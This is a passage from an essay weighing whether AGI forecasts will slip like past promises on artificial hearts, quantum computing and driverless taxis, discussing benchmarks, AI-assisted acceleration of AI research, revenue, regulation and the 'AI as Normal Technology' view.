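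| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* | Cheapest models to match a level, 2023 to 2025 | 16 to 60 times | 1.1 to 1.7 |

Even the slowest of these is fast compared with progress on artificial hearts. But better algorithms can also partly substitute for better machines in other fields, such as quantum computing. Between 2019 and 2025, Gidney's improvements cut the number of qubits needed to break RSA-2048 by a factor of about 1.6 a year.

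### Good scores and the work people want done

According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, most AI benchmarks become too easy within a few years or even months. METR's uncertainty range for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, ran from 5 to 66 hours because so few of METR's tasks were hard enough. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe capabilities as getting harder to measure even as they improve.

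A more damaging objection comes from quantum computing, where IBM delivered its promised qubit counts on schedule for three years without producing a useful machine. AI systems' test scores may likewise be rising faster than their ability to do real work. METR reported in its research *Notes* that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written code changes that passed a standard test.

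Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates of task length based on benchmarks with records of work inside OpenAI and Google. The estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's, for tasks that AI completes 80 per cent of the time. If the figures for real work also doubled every four months, OpenAI's would be

4 × log₂ 33 ≈ 20 months

behind the estimate. That would be a delay, and not a very long one. But Naam also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly than the projections between June and October, so the lag may be getting longer.

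OpenAI's own results vary widely by task. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, completed 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models.

The two groups may differ in how easily a computer can check the answer. Reinforcement learning works well when answers are easy to check, as in mathematics and coding. Newsroom America reports that METR also asked models to design new tests for AI, and that METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of a speed-up in three of four measures, all of it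 associated with models trained to reason. But work that is hard to check may not have sped up in the same way.

The analogy with qubits is too pessimistic, because an AI-generated proof is a finished result rather than a component like a qubit. But LIGO's designers could calculate how sensitive the detector had to be to succeed, whereas nobody knows what loss or time horizon would amount to AGI. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

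### Products that pay for the next step

People buy imperfect AI, whereas nobody would buy an unfinished artificial heart or Mars spacecraft. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from about $2 billion in 2023 to more than $20 billion at the end of 2025. The company still spent more than it earned, so investors paid for much of the research.

Ventricular assist devices sold too, and they took money and attention from the total artificial heart. AI products could do the same, since a chip that answers customers' questions is not training a new model. Suppose that a company uses all its computers for research, then gives 60 per cent of them to customers. If the revenue lets it triple the total number, research has

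0.4 × 3 = 1.2 times

as much computing as before. If the total only doubles, research has 0.8 times as much. The heart institute had a more or less fixed budget, whereas AI companies' budgets have grown quickly, although a slump in sales or investment could change that.

The product is also closer to the goal. Engineers could not turn an assist pump into a total heart by improving it, whereas a company can sell a coding model and use the same model to write its successor's code. That advantage is smaller if AGI turns out to need abilities that few customers pay for. (Rising investment is a separate argument for faster progress, and it would apply to any goal whose funding grew as quickly.)

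### AI that speeds up AI research

If AI can do part of AI researchers' work, past progress in AI may be a poor guide to future progress. Heart pumps are different, because a heart pump can't do any of the work of designing the next one.

METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 studying how much the company's AI R&D had accelerated. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the fullest outside study of the subject, though Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores on a combined capability index had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that this figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending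 on the analysis and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models.

Doubling overall progress requires more than doubling researchers' speed. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. (She works at METR but took no part in the study.) Capabilities grow through better algorithms and through more computing power. If each used to provide half the growth, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to provide one and a half times the old total. They must therefore improve

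1.5 / 0.5 = 3 times

as fast as before. Algorithms in turn come from researchers' labour and from computers for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that output rises with the square root of labour. Improving algorithms two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times the labour. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she guesses that the present figure is about ten.

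Anthropic's staff informally report a similar figure, about 12. Such reports deserve caution because experienced programmers in a 2025 METR experiment took 19 per cent longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them about 20 per cent faster. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that later models appear to speed programmers up.

| Claim | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's scores are rising faster | 1.9 times the earlier rate | Measured; 95% interval 1.5 to 2.8 |
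| AI causes most of the present speed-up | About 80% | METR's tentative judgement |
| Anthropic's researchers get more done | About 12 times as much | Informal reports by staff |
| The same | About 10 times as much | Cotra's calculation |
| AI does the research itself under supervision | March 2028 | OpenAI's target |
| Progress keeps accelerating by itself | None | Expected by some researchers, not observed |

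The second row is the hardest to check. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's running thread begun in 2024, offers another explanation. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason, and no one credited that to AI assistants, which were not good enough. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed about a year later, and it may have just been late to the same technique. METR accepts that other causes probably mattered in late 2025 but thinks AI explains most of the speed-up now. Anthropic removed the part that gives the reasons for this view, and outsiders can't settle the question without seeing them.

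Whether the speed-up feeds on itself is a further question. Suppose that an improvement of 10 points speeds up research enough to produce another 5, which produce another 2.5, and so on. The total is

10 / (1 − 0.5) = 20 points,

a useful doubling that then stops. If the first 10 points led to 12 and the 12 to 14.4, progress would keep accelerating. Davidson thinks METR's results make full automation of AI research likely to come sooner, but he made only a moderate update towards runaway acceleration. A twofold speed-up has already happened without a shortage of computers for experiments stopping it, and such a shortage could still appear later. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic removed that analysis too.

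Chips are a precedent for a technology that helps to improve itself, since engineers have long used computers to design better computers. Progress was fast for decades but did not keep accelerating, because each step also got harder. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated in 2020 that doubling chip density took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. AI could differ by doing the researchers' work as well as providing their tools, and OpenAI is trying to build AI that can do this.

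OpenAI has kept one date in this area, for a weaker version of an AI researcher. In autumn 2025 it promised an automated "research intern" by September 2026, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that it had met the goal. The term means a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. OpenAI defined the goal and measured the result itself, and people still choose its research priorities.

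### Permission

A surgeon needs approval before implanting an experimental heart, and an airline needs it before carrying passengers. A company can train a model and test it privately without approval. If AGI is defined as a capability, the first AGI could exist before any regulator had considered it.

AGI can be developed without regulatory approval, but so can some other deferred goals. Nobody needs a license to break RSA-2048 with a quantum computer in a laboratory, yet the promised dates for doing so have slipped for more than 25 years. Approval also matters for AI once it starts to diagnose patients, drive cars or represent people in court.

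Governments and companies may also slow the development itself. Kaplan describes a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for companies to pause at agreed levels of loss until they can better understand and monitor their models. The companies would adopt these limits individually, and Lorica reports that Anthropic worries a limit on pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Anthropic's policy already names "dramatically accelerated" progress as a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from July had crossed an early-warning threshold. A deliberate pause would delay AGI without showing that it was hard to build, much as Mars dates slipped when nobody paid for the mission.

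### Driverless taxis

Driverless taxis are a test of the argument about software, because cars, cameras and motors already existed and most of the missing part was a program that could drive. Several companies promised driverless taxis by dates that have passed.

| Who promised | Year | Promise | Date given | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google | 2012 | Driverless cars for ordinary people | 2017 | Open to the public in part of Phoenix from October 2020 |
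| Ford | 2016 | A mass-produced taxi with no steering wheel | 2021 | Missed; its partner Argo AI closed in 2022 |
| General Motors | 2017 | A large-scale service | 2019 | Small service in San Francisco in 2022; funding ended in 2024 |
| Waymo | 2018 | Up to a million trips a day | About 2022 | Missed; about 57,000 a day in early 2026 |
| Elon Musk, Tesla | 2019 | More than a million robotaxis | 2020 | Small service in Austin from June 2025, at first with an employee in each car |

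Waymo, which began as Google's project, took eight years to do in one suburban area what Brin had promised in five. Taking 1.6 times as long as promised is ordinary for a large engineering project. By February 2026 Waymo was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas, including Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Miami. In China, Baidu reported about 250,000 a week in the autumn of 2025. But the strict goal of a car that can drive itself anywhere a person can is still unmet.

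Programmers could change the driving software in a day. Showing that the new version was safe took far longer, because fatal crashes are rare. Americans have about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated how far a car would have to drive without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it did no worse:

−ln(0.05) / (1.09 / 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles.

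A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to gather the evidence, and a major software change could make some of it obsolete. Simulation helps, but it can leave out situations nobody thought of.

Unusual situations still limit Waymo's service. When a power cut put out traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped in the road, and the company suspended rides. The cars drive only in areas the company has mapped and tested, and remote staff help when the software can't determine how to proceed. Snow is harder for the cars to drive in than rain. California also requires permits from two agencies.

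Driving therefore supports the first premise only in part. Software can improve quickly where mistakes do little harm and a computer can detect them, as with mathematical proofs, but where mistakes are rare and dangerous, developers have to wait for evidence from real-world use, as they do with a heart pump. Most definitions of AGI include both kinds of work.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor generalised this point in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did. Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electric motors, because owners had to redesign buildings and reorganise work, not just replace the steam engine.

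"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes progress in AI methods from useful applications and from adoption, and argues that different things limit the speed of each. A model can pass an exam long before an organisation trusts it to do the job. One of the paper's examples is a program for predicting sepsis that did well in its developer's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. By August 2024, about 40 per cent of American adults of working age had used generative AI, but it assisted with at most 3.5 per cent of working hours.

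However, the same survey also shows that people are adopting AI faster than earlier technologies such as the internet, which had reached only about 20 per cent of adults after a comparable time. AI runs on phones and computers that users already own. An AI system that could take over a whole job might also require companies to reorganise less than motors did, because they could give it the same instructions they give an employee, though no system yet fits into most jobs so easily.

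A stronger reply is that AI companies can use a new model internally on the day it works, without waiting for hospitals or law firms. If AI mainly speeds up AI research, slow adoption elsewhere will not delay the next model much. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that developers also need feedback from real use to make AI reliable, as the driverless taxi companies did. Naam's figures give that answer some support, since AI agents fell well short of their benchmark scores even inside the companies that built them.

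Some of this dispute arises because the two sides are predicting different events. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly forecast effects on work and society, whereas predicted dates for AGI usually refer to a capability. A system could meet a definition of AGI in 2028 and still take until the 2050s to transform medicine. In late 2025 they wrote a joint article with several of the people who wrote *AI 2027*. Both sides agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI" existed, and that strong AGI would not, but they still disagreed about how soon strong AGI would come.

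### Which premises survive

The best reason to treat AGI as an exception is that AI can speed up AI research. The other deferred goals have nothing close to this. Scores at Anthropic have been improving faster, although it is uncertain how much of the speedup AI caused. The claim that the acceleration will compound is still a forecast.

AGI researchers can retry faster than people building hardware when results are easy to check. Progress in AI is also fast and measurable, and much better documented than progress on artificial hearts or Mars missions, but the measurements don't show how far away AGI is. Revenue helps as long as it enlarges the research budget. The lack of a regulator makes little difference, since quantum computers had none either and were still late.
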